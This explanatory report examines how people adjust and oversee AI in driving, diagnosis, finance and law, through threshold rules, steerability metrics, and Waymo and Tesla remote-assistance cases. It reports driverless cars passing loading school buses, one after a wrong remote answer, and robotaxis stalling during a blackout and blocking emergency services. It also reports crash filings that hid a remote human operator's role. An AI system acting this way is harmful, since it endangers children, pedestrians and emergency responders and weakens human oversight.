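# Steerability and Human Adjustment of AI in High-Stakes Decisions: Driving, Diagnosis, Finance and Law

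## What it means to adjust a system that makes serious decisions

AI systems drive taxis, mark suspicious spots on mammograms, score loan applicants and estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Some act on their own, while others advise a doctor, bank or judge who makes the decision. In both cases, people can usually change the results. A radiologist can disregard a mark on an image, a bank can move its cut-off score, and an engineer can retrain a model on better records. How well these methods work is a separate question from how accurate the system is without intervention.

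Steerability is how reliably a system's behaviour changes in the way a person asks, and only in that way. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) distinguished it from producibility, the range of outputs a generative model can produce. They showed users an output that a model had already produced and asked them to get the model to produce it again. The image and language models in the study made high-quality outputs but did badly on this test, even though they were able to produce what the users wanted. For systems that work through long tasks, *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) adds that the system should show when there is a real choice to make and respond when a person steps in. A coding agent that obeys every order but never pauses before an irreversible step gives its user little chance to steer it.

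None of this makes a steerable system a good one. It will follow a mistaken doctor into the mistake.

### Seven levers

A lever is any point at which a person can change a system's decision. The levers below are ordered roughly from the surface of a system inward, with shutdown last because it removes the system from the decision. The holders given are the usual ones, but who holds a lever varies with contracts, laws and technical access.

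| Lever | What the person does | Who normally holds it | How many decisions it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | States a goal or a rule | The professional or user; the developer, for standing instructions | One task, or all of them if the instruction stands |
| Answer to a query | Replies when the system stops and asks | The professional or operator on duty | One |
| Override | Replaces the system's output with another decision | The professional | One |
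| Threshold | Moves the score above which the system acts | The institution, within limits the developer sets | Every case that scores between the old and the new threshold |
| Training data | Corrects or adds examples and retrains | The developer; sometimes an institution with its own records | Possibly all, and it is hard to predict which |
| Internal state | Alters the computation while the model runs | The developer, or a researcher with access to the model's internals | All, for as long as the alteration is on |
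| Shutdown | Stops the system | The operator, for one machine; the institution, developer or regulator, for all | All, until someone restarts it |

Patients, borrowers and defendants hardly appear in the third column. They can instruct a chatbot or switch off their own car, but for most decisions about them, they have to persuade someone else to make the adjustment.

Adjustments to the same system can affect one decision or many, as kidney allocation shows. In the United States, a kidney from a deceased donor is offered to compatible patients one at a time, in ranked order, while the organ deteriorates. Nearly 30% of the kidneys that surgeons recovered in 2023 never reached a patient. To place a difficult kidney quickly, the organisation in charge of it can depart from the list, passing over patients ranked higher. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues,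 2026) presents a model that recommends when to do so. The model applies readable rules about the donor and the organ, and refers a kidney to an expert when its rules conflict or the evidence is too thin. It did so for 1,393 of 21,574 test kidneys, or 6.5%. An expert who decides a referred case affects only that kidney, whereas deleting one of the model's 113 rules can change the recommendation for a whole class of kidneys, and changing the relative weight of the two possible mistakes moves the threshold for all of them.

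Reviewing 113 rules instead of 21,574 organs is appealing, but it has not yet been tried in practice. In the tests, a more complex model stood in for the expert on the returned kidneys, and a language-model agent checked the rules against published research. The agent kept 62 rules, referred 43 to physicians and proposed reversing eight. Pollack and colleagues leave the question of how clinicians would read, trust or override such rules to future work.

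Institutions can also make some of the deeper adjustments. By default, the mammography software in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* marks findings that score above 60 out of 100, but the user can set a different threshold beforehand. Hospitals may even influence the training data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, was fine-tuned on each site's past inpatients before its alerts went live.

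Changing a model's internal state is the least familiar way to adjust it. In activation steering, an engineer adds a chosen direction to that state as the model runs. A person can also correct a human-readable concept that the model computes on the way to its answer. Shutdown is the most familiar adjustment, but it can be less safe than it looks because it leaves the decision to someone else and may, for example, leave a car stopped in a traffic lane.

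### Why adjustment matters more when stakes are high

Models learn from past cases, and a case is often dangerous because few past cases resemble it. For example, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* compares the hospitals three weeks before and three weeks after their first COVID-19 case. The share of patients setting off a sepsis alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, staff received 43% more alerts. The figures don't show how many alerts were errors, and some of the extra ones may well have been correct. But the same alert threshold now produced a very different workload, and somebody had to be in a position to notice this and decide whether to change the threshold.

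Other disagreements would remain even if predictions were perfect. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* reports a survey in which 92.9% of respondents would give priority for a liver to patients with a better predicted chance of survival, and 78.6% to patients predicted to take their medicines. Only 24.7% would use predicted criminality. Even if a model could predict all three equally well, which of them should count would still be a question about values, and a system that learned one answer in training needs to let people revisit it.

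Someone also has to answer for the result. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an Air Canada chatbot that told a passenger he could claim a discounted fare after his trip, which the airline's rules did not allow. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal disagreed. Patients seem to expect similar accountability in medicine. *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology* reports that 71% of respondents thought the doctor should be responsible for decisions involving AI, while 9% disagreed. Holding doctors responsible is fair only if they can change the decision.

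### The threshold rule

Mistakes in these fields also differ in severity. A needless follow-up scan causes a patient some worry and takes an afternoon, while a missed tumour may be fatal. A system that treats the two mistakes as equally bad will use the wrong threshold for ordering a scan. The right threshold can be found with a short calculation.

Let $p$ be the probability that a person has the condition in question. Let $C_{FP}$ be the cost of a false alarm and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Acting is a mistake only if the person does not have the condition, so its average cost is $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. Doing nothing is a mistake only if the person does, so its average cost is $p\,C_{FN}$. Acting is cheaper when

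$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN}.$$

Adding $p\,C_{FP}$ to both sides gives $C_{FP} < p\,(C_{FP}+C_{FN})$, and therefore the rule: act when

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}.$$

This reasoning in medicine dates back to at least *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which derived one probability at which a doctor should order a test and another at which the doctor should treat without testing. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) set out the machine learning version.

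In an invented example, a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, so the risk threshold for sending a patient for further tests is $1/(1+20) = 1/21$, or about 4.8%. If 1,000 patients each have a 5% risk, testing them all produces 950 false alarms, or 950 units of harm. Testing none of them produces 50 misses at 20 units each, or 1,000 units, so testing does slightly less harm. At a 4% risk, testing produces 960 units and waiting produces 800, so waiting does less harm.

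A correctly set system can flag people who are almost certainly healthy. Anyone who sees this without knowing how the threshold weighs missed illness against false alarms will probably conclude that the system is broken. Elkan gives a parallel from banking, where it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If they are equally bad, the threshold is one half. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) treats a miss as five times as bad, which gives a threshold of one sixth. In the kidney model, a kidney is "hard to place" if none of the first 100 offers would succeed. Pollack and colleagues count the possible loss of a usable kidney as twice as bad as needlessly bypassing the list, so their model favours leaving the list once the chance that a kidney is hard to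 place passes one third.

The rule depends heavily on $p$ being accurate. Elkan notes that naive Bayesian classifiers, a common family of models, tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 while still ranking cases in the correct order. For these models, the practical course is to find the threshold by trial on real cases. The kidney model uses a more cautious method, computing a 99% confidence interval for each probability and counting a rule only if the whole interval falls on one side of the threshold.

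The threshold also depends on whose losses the formula counts. A bank can calculate a usable threshold by weighing lost principal against lost profit, while giving no weight to the hardship of the applicants it refuses. The arithmetic works whichever losses are included, so whoever sets the ratio makes a moral choice on behalf of everyone the system scores. They usually make it once, and often without those people knowing that there was a ratio to set.

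### Measuring whether an adjustment worked

A major advantage of adjusting a system's threshold is that the side effect is known in advance. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity, the share of true cases the system catches, and reduces specificity, the share of harmless cases it leaves alone, though either may stay the same. Instructions in ordinary language don't guarantee such predictable effects. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to measure the effects of these instructions.

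Their task was rewriting text. They scored every text on four scales from 0 to 1: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. A text is then a point in a four-dimensional space. Call the original $z_0$, the version the user wants $z^*$, and the version the model delivers $\hat z$. The steering error is the distance between what the user wanted and what the user got:

$$\text{steering error} = \lVert z^* - \hat z \rVert .$$

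That error has a part that lies along the requested change, $z^* - z_0$, and a part at right angles to it. Marking these $\parallel$ and $\perp$, the two measures are

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\lVert (z^*-\hat z)_{\parallel}\rVert}{\lVert z^*-z_0\rVert}, \qquad \text{side effects} = \frac{\lVert (z^*-\hat z)_{\perp}\rVert}{\lVert \hat z-z_0\rVert}.$$

Miscalibration is how far the system overshoots or undershoots the change the user requested, as a share of that change. Orthogonality, the paper's term for its side-effect measure, is the amount of change in directions the user didn't ask for, as a share of the change that actually took place.

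Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a user wants to raise a text's difficulty from 0.3 to 0.7 and keep its formality at 0.3. The model returns a text with difficulty 0.5 and formality 0.6. Difficulty is 0.2 short of the requested 0.4 increase, so miscalibration is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. Formality rose by 0.3, out of a total movement of about 0.36, which gives a side-effect score of 0.83. A user who checked only the difficulty would call this a partial success and miss the change in formality.

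Real models behaved rather like that. Across 2,048 requests, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for random guessing. Larger models were better calibrated. In the Llama 3.1 family, miscalibration fell from 0.667 in the small model to 0.455 in the large one. Side effects barely changed. The best median score was 0.718, at which the unrequested part of a change is slightly larger than the part the user wanted. Models did worse when a request combined qualities that don't usually go together, such as harder to read but less formal. The error for these requests was 0.535, compared with 0.404 for requests that followed the usual pairing.

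Better prompts improved calibration but left severe side effects. Generating many answers and keeping the best one helped, but each doubling of the number of answers cut the median error by at most 0.031. Further training a small model on just two scales cut its average error from 0.300 to 0.119. Its side-effect score rose from 0.147 to 0.160, though the untrained model had scored lower partly because it returned the source text unchanged for 13.2% of requests, which causes no side effects. Error and side effects should therefore be interpreted together.

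The formality of a film synopsis is very different from a diagnosis, and the models in this study are now old, but newer tests point the same way, at least for methods that act on a model's internal state. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tracks how steering one behaviour changes the others in a list of 67. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that such methods often failed to produce the intended behaviour and could substantially worsen the model's performance on the underlying task. In one comparison, an internal method slightly beat plain prompting at the opening decision about whether to use a tool, 42.00% to 40.50%, but lost 16.25% to 24.50% once the exchange continued, so a test of the first response alone would have missed the reversal.

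### Whether people want to be able to modify these systems

Over half of the 150 Americans surveyed by Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) in *Position* rated a means of adjusting an AI system's reasoning as essential or very desirable. In one scenario, the respondent was a hospital administrator using AI to decide which patient receives a kidney when staff are short. Another involved a family's driverless car in an unavoidable accident.

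Respondents also ranked six imaginary systems for each scenario. Their first choice was a system that reasons as they would, is easy to understand and can be modified. A system with the same human-like reasoning that could not be modified came second, ahead of an understandable, modifiable system whose reasoning was unlike their own. Respondents wanted to be able to modify a system, but they wanted familiar reasoning more. They also rated how much various qualities would affect their trust, on a scale from 0 to 5. Adjustability scored 0.55 points higher in high-stakes settings than in low-stakes ones (95% interval 0.33 to 0.79), and a clear explanation scored 0.80 points higher.

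The wording limits what one can conclude from this. Respondents ranked the systems assuming all were equally accurate, which removes the hardest trade-off, since a human change may well make a system less accurate. The question also concerned adjusting the strategy in advance, not overriding a decision at the bedside. And the sample was a general online one, which may not represent surgeons or people waiting for a kidney. According to *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, studies of British transplant recipients found them open to clinical AI but wary of leaving it unsupervised in high-stakes tasks.

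### Three questions for any lever

People can want the ability to adjust a system without benefiting from it. Those who defend human adjustment usually promise that it makes decisions more transparent, accountable and adaptable, and each of these promises can be checked.

Adjusting a system depends partly on whether the person can see what to change. One rule in the kidney model takes an organ off the list when its general quality score is good but the donor's creatinine, a sign of kidney injury, is above 3.765 mg/dL. A physician who knows the recent studies of injured donor kidneys can dispute the creatinine clause. If the model gave only a score, the physician could only accept or reject it. An explanation that does not match the model's real computation may be worse than none, because it leads the person to correct the wrong part.

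One test of an adjustment is whether it can be traced to someone with real power over it. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, describe "meaningful human control", an idea that grew out of the debate on autonomous weapons, as a combination of understanding, intervention and traceable responsibility. Li and colleagues make the test more concrete by asking whether the responsible party has the evidence, and the authority to review, override and abort. Automated cars can easily fail this test. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) points out that responsibility for an automated car may lie with a government, a regulator, a manufacturer and a driver at once. Of these, only the driver is in the car. European law already requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems, but naming someone as responsible does not give that person the evidence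 or authority to do it.

An adjustment should be judged by whether it improves decisions when conditions differ. Overriding a single decision leaves a clear record but does nothing for the next patient, whereas moving a threshold helps or harms everyone whose score is near it. The British study *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms, where it caught 54.1% of cancers against 43.7% for the first human reader, with slightly lower specificity. When the researchers then ran the system at 12 working sites, without letting it affect care, the incoming data differed enough from the old data that the threshold needed recalibrating. A hospital can learn whether recalibration helps only by counting, afterwards, the cancers found and the healthy women called back.

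## Driverless taxis that ask a remote person for help

In February 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, operated in six American cities. It had about 3,000 cars and about 70 people on duty at any moment to answer the cars' requests for help, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The industry calls this work remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle information or advice without driving it. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes and accelerates over a data link. Waymo relies on remote assistance. Tesla also allows remote driving as a last resort, and several of its robotaxis have crashed while people were driving them remotely.

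### How a request works

The car initiates the request, and no one at Waymo monitors the moving taxis ready to step in. When the software encounters something ambiguous, it sends a request, and a dispatch system matches it with an available agent whom Waymo has certified for that type of question. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site where the cones are arranged oddly and the car needs help determining which lane they close.

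The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected around it, and can rewind the video to see what led to the situation. Many requests are simple questions with short answers, and some have little to do with driving, such as whether the cabin is clean. For harder requests, the agent can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path. On one blocked, narrow street, an agent helped a car make room for a truck by using a private driveway, which the software normally avoids.

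The remote agent's answer reaches the car as advice. The software keeps control of the car while it waits, then checks the reply against its current sensor data. In its letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), Waymo described a car that delayed following a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it, then followed the suggestion once the road was clear. The time from request to reply averages seconds, after which the agent is available to help other cars.

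The car usually works out the answer before a remote agent replies, and it sometimes asks for help when it could have gone ahead anyway. A raw count of requests would therefore exaggerate how much people direct these cars, which is one of Waymo's reasons for calling the count immaterial. Senator Edward J. Markey also asked what share of requests ended with a person changing the car's plan. That figure would be more useful, but Waymo withheld it as a trade secret. None of the seven companies Markey wrote to would disclose how often its staff step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by his office.

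Two arrangements give people more direct control. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to get it out of a lane on a fast road. The company told Markey that nobody had used it outside training. People at the scene can also drive the car themselves. During a shooting in Austin, a police officer got into a Waymo, switched off the automated driving with the company's help and drove the car into a parking garage. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that the whole episode took less than three minutes. That is a long time at the scene of a shooting, though reasonable for moving an unfamiliar car.

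### Remote driving at Tesla

Tesla described a different policy in its March 2026 letter to Markey. Its remote operators may drive a car directly once every other option has failed. They can take over only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and the software limits them to 10 mph.

Two Tesla robotaxis crashed in Austin while remote operators were driving them. In July 2025, a car wouldn't move forward, and the safety monitor on board asked for help. The operator took control, accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another monitor asked for help with navigation, and the operator who took over drove into a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes both crashes using Tesla's filings. Neither car had a passenger, according to Engadget's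 *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

Both speeds are below Tesla's cap. A cap limits the damage that a remote driver can do, but it doesn't improve the driver's view of the road. Signal delay adds to the difficulty. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 9 mph, a car covers about 1.2 metres in that time, and it travels further while the operator reacts. Tesla didn't tell Markey what its delay was. Waymo's median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 from those abroad. The higher figure is close to the danger level for remote driving, but delay matters much less when someone is telling a car which lane is closed.

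Three more cars crashed under remote drivers in 2026. One hit a hidden tree stump in Houston at 2 mph in May. In August, one hit a parked SUV in Dallas at about 0.4 mph and another hit a dumpster in Austin at about 1 mph, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*. Crash reports leave out remote interventions that went well, so every intervention in Tesla's reports ended in a collision, a pattern Electrek finds telling. Without knowing how many went well, nobody outside Tesla can say whether its remote drivers crash often.

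*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter post highly critical of Tesla, found no remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Amazon's Zoox had filed since 2021. One would expect this, since neither company lets anyone drive its cars remotely. But when one of these cars gets stuck, it has to wait for advice it can use or for a person to retrieve it, and in the wrong place that wait can do more harm than a minor collision.

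### A wrong answer in Austin

Advice can also cause harm. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind the Waymo did the same, and there was no crash.

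This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents for the federal government. The NTSB published these preliminary findings in March 2026, before it had determined a probable cause.

The car had stopped correctly, and the remote agent's answer led it to drive on. Markey's office asked whether the agent held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had given the agent an outdated picture. Distance is unlikely to have been the cause, since the agent was in Michigan, where Waymo has one of its American centres, rather than in the Philippines, where its overseas agents work. The office also asked why the car followed the advice at all, which is harder to answer.

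Every company told Markey that its software would refuse unsafe advice. The cyclist example shows how this can work when the danger is an object in the car's path, which the sensors can detect whatever the agent says. But when the software requests help because it is unsure what a signal means, it has little evidence for overruling a wrong reply. That is probably what went wrong here, though the NTSB has not said so.

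One remedy would be to treat the reply as evidence and not as permission. In an invented example, suppose that the car puts the chance of active signals at 80%, and that agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

$$\frac{0.8\times 0.02}{0.8\times 0.02+0.2\times 0.98}\approx 0.075,$$

or about 7.5%. If driving past a loading school bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the threshold rule tells the car to wait whenever that chance exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. A single "No" from a rather reliable agent comes nowhere near. Even a second, independent "No" would leave the chance at about 0.17%, so the car should still wait for the bus to move off.

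A ratio of 1,000 to 1 is reasonable when waiting causes, at worst, a delay of a minute or two, but not when hundreds of cars wait at once, as happened in San Francisco three weeks earlier.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark along major roads. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday. But the software sometimes asks a remote agent to confirm that it's safe to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the outage caused a spike in these requests, which led to a backlog, and that slow replies added to the congestion.

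The city's account is harsher. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), reporting on a public hearing in March 2026, said that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed the emergency services, delaying one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the disruption. Waymo apologised at the hearing and said that the surge had also slowed its hotline for first responders. It declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many agents it had for each car.

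A short calculation shows how a system that copes on ordinary days can fail this badly. The average number of agents busy at any moment is

$$\text{agents busy} = \frac{\text{number of cars}\times\text{time per answer}}{\text{time between one car's requests}}.$$

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and a remote agent takes 30 seconds to answer each request. These figures are illustrative because Waymo does not disclose its own. If each car asks for help once every 50 minutes, or 3,000 seconds, the requests keep $1{,}000\times 30/3{,}000 = 10$ agents busy. If each car asks once every 5 minutes, the requests keep 100 agents busy.

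Suppose the company has 20 agents, twice its ordinary need. (Waymo's 70 agents for 3,000 cars is about 23 per thousand, though some of those cars will be parked and agents have other work.) Twenty agents can answer 40 requests a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars gets an answer once every 25 minutes. In those 25 minutes, a car drives for four and a half minutes, waits for 20 and spends half a minute on its answer. If cars stand still until they hear back, about 800 of the 1,000 are stopped in the road at any moment. Doubling the staff to 40 would still leave about 600 waiting.

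On an ordinary day, requests come from scattered cars with unrelated problems, so the total stays fairly steady and a modest reserve of agents is enough. A blackout gives every car in the area the same problem within minutes. No company will pay 90 people to sit idle in case that happens, so a solution is more likely to come from changing what the cars do while they wait, the order in which agents respond to them and how often they request help.

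A car that keeps moving safely or gets out of the way while it waits for remote help would count as Level 4, the industry's term for a vehicle that can handle all the driving, including emergencies, within set limits. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law scholar who works on automated driving, argues that a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, may belong at the less autonomous Level 3. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that an unanswered request for help should never affect a truck's safety, because the truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. The principle is sound, but a busy city street has fewer places to pull over.

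The order in which agents answer the queue matters because some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. An agent who clears the car at the front of a jam may free six behind it that could not move until then. Before Waymo explained what had happened, Smith suggested that possible causes included poor management of the queue, a failure of the phone network, and cars that rejected every suggestion. Waymo's explanation best fits an overloaded queue, and the company later told the city that it had introduced a form of triage.

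After the blackout, Waymo's main change was to make its cars ask less often. It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small. It began giving every car information about regional power outages so that the cars could cross dark junctions "more decisively". Waymo thus raised the threshold of doubt at which a car stops to ask.

Waymo hasn't published how often agents had caught a mistake at a dark signal, so it's unclear whether this change made the cars safer. Crossing 7,000 dark signals is good evidence that the software can handle them, but a person had confirmed an unknown number of those crossings. The change also applies only to power cuts. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof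 that the cars can cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could darken the signals, damage the roads and cut the phone network at the same time, and information about the power supply would help only with the dark signals.

### Changing every car at once

Waymo had also used a fleet-wide update to deal with school buses, eight weeks before the agent in Michigan answered "No". In the autumn of 2025, its cars in Atlanta and Austin were slowing or stopping for school buses and then driving on while the lights still flashed. Waymo had designed the software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses, so a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes this explanation from the company's filing. Passing loading buses was an unintended side effect of the design.

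The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation in October. Waymo finished updating the affected cars remotely on 17 November, so none had to go to a garage. On 10 December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, which put the repair on the public record.

The Austin school district had documented 19 violations by Waymo vehicles since the start of the school year, including one in which a car drove past just after a pupil had crossed in front of it, while the pupil was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., a little over eight hours a day, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo to ask whether it had complied or planned to.

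Waymo refused the district's request. "They did not agree with our risk assessment," the district's police chief told CNN, in remarks that Wilkins repeats in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*. The district had cameras on its buses, a record of each violation and responsibility for the children, but it had no control over the taxis and could only ask Waymo to act.

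Waymo's reason was that the problem had largely gone away. Mauricio Peña, its chief safety officer, said that after the update its cars did better around school buses than human drivers do. That may well be true on average. On East Oltorf Street, five other vehicles, presumably driven by people, passed the bus without stopping, while the Waymo stopped before passing it. But the violations continued. On 19 December, a Waymo slowed but did not fully stop as an adult and a child crossed in front of it to reach a bus. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* reports that cameras had caught at least 22 violations by then.

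On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether the recall had fixed the defect. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, when every car was supposed to have the repair. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, as reported in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

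The regulator's finding and Waymo's reply can both be true. The cars ran the faulty software for about three months after its release on 20 August 2025, and the period after the repair was much longer. Most incidents could therefore fall after the repair even if the weekly rate had dropped. A lower rate would still fall short of Waymo's promise in the recall that the cars would stay where they were until the bus had finished. Waymo's count of citations can also miss violations, because someone has to record the car and issue a ticket. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when fewer school buses run.

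The incidents may also have several causes. The car in the January incident moved after an agent told it the signals were off, and a repair to the rule about obstructing buses would not have prevented that. NHTSA has said it will look for the causes of the later incidents and assess the repair. If wrong answers from agents caused many of those incidents, Waymo will need to change its prompts, its training or the weight its cars give to a reply.

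Waymo's overall safety record is still very good. By the company's count, over their first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. It also reports 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, which its spokespeople describe as twelve times fewer. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. No school bus incident had hurt anyone when Waymo announced the recall.

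These figures are a strong argument against taking the cars off the road altogether. They are less relevant to the district's request, which concerned certain hours of the school day and one kind of mistake. Encounters with children getting off a bus make up a tiny part of the 127 million miles, so the cars could handle them badly without much effect on the total until one hit a child. In January 2026, NHTSA opened a separate investigation after a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica.

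### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone", compared the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that buckles in a crash to protect the people inside (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). When a complex system fails, the nearest person may be blamed for something they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

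In 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but they charged the safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking away from the road. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vasquez made a mistake, but so did Uber, by relying on one person to stay alert while supervising a system that rarely needed help.

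In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami divided responsibility for a fatal crash between the driver and Tesla on 1 August 2025. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, in 2019 with Autopilot on, a driver-assistance system that the driver has to supervise. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages.

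Tesla blamed McGee alone. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot's control of the speed, so Tesla argued that he had taken charge of the car. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had exaggerated what it could do. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and the plaintiffs in effect argued that Tesla had encouraged it. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside.

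The agent in Michigan is a better candidate for Elish's crumple zone than McGee, who had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and a view of the road. The agent had only a video feed and a question to answer. In public, at least, the blame has gone to the company. Waymo received 12 citations over school buses in less than two months of 2025, and the NTSB has not named the agent. Inside the company, the agent may bear more of the consequences. Waymo told Markey that it measures agents on correctness and handling time, and that it decertifies them instantly for mistakes until they have had more training. Retraining someone who misread a school bus is sensible. But Waymo's engineers let a one-word answer send the car past the bus, and even good agents will sometimes be wrong, especially when speed counts in their favour.

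Tesla's crash reports have the opposite fault, because they can hide the human's role. Motorhead found that Tesla had reported its automated system as engaged in all five crashes that happened while a remote person was driving. Two of the reports mentioned a remote operator only in the written narrative, not in the field for the type of driver. Tesla had those narratives withheld as confidential business information until May 2026. Before then, anyone who looked up the July 2025 crash in the federal data had good reason to blame the software for hitting the fence.

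## Doctors who are free to reject a diagnostic suggestion

On East Oltorf Street, a car acted on a person's wrong answer. In medicine the roles are usually reversed, with the software suggesting a diagnosis and a doctor deciding whether to act on it. The doctor can reject any suggestion, and the makers of these tools rely heavily on that freedom. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) point out in *First, do NOHARM* that language models can't reliably signal when they are unsure, yet developers expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it.

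### Automation bias

Automation bias can cause errors of commission, in which a doctor acts on wrong advice without checking it properly, and errors of omission, in which a doctor misses a necessary step because the machine didn't suggest it. Researchers first described the bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, gives an example from cardiology. When software wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the mistake in a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients received heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners they didn't need.

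A doctor can reject bad advice only after suspecting that it is bad. That suspicion normally comes from the doctor's own reading of the case. But Skitka and colleagues, quoted in *Black Box Warning*, argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to think hard about what they have. Checking also takes time, and it changes nothing when the suggestion is right. After a few hundred correct suggestions, a doctor would need unusual discipline to keep checking.

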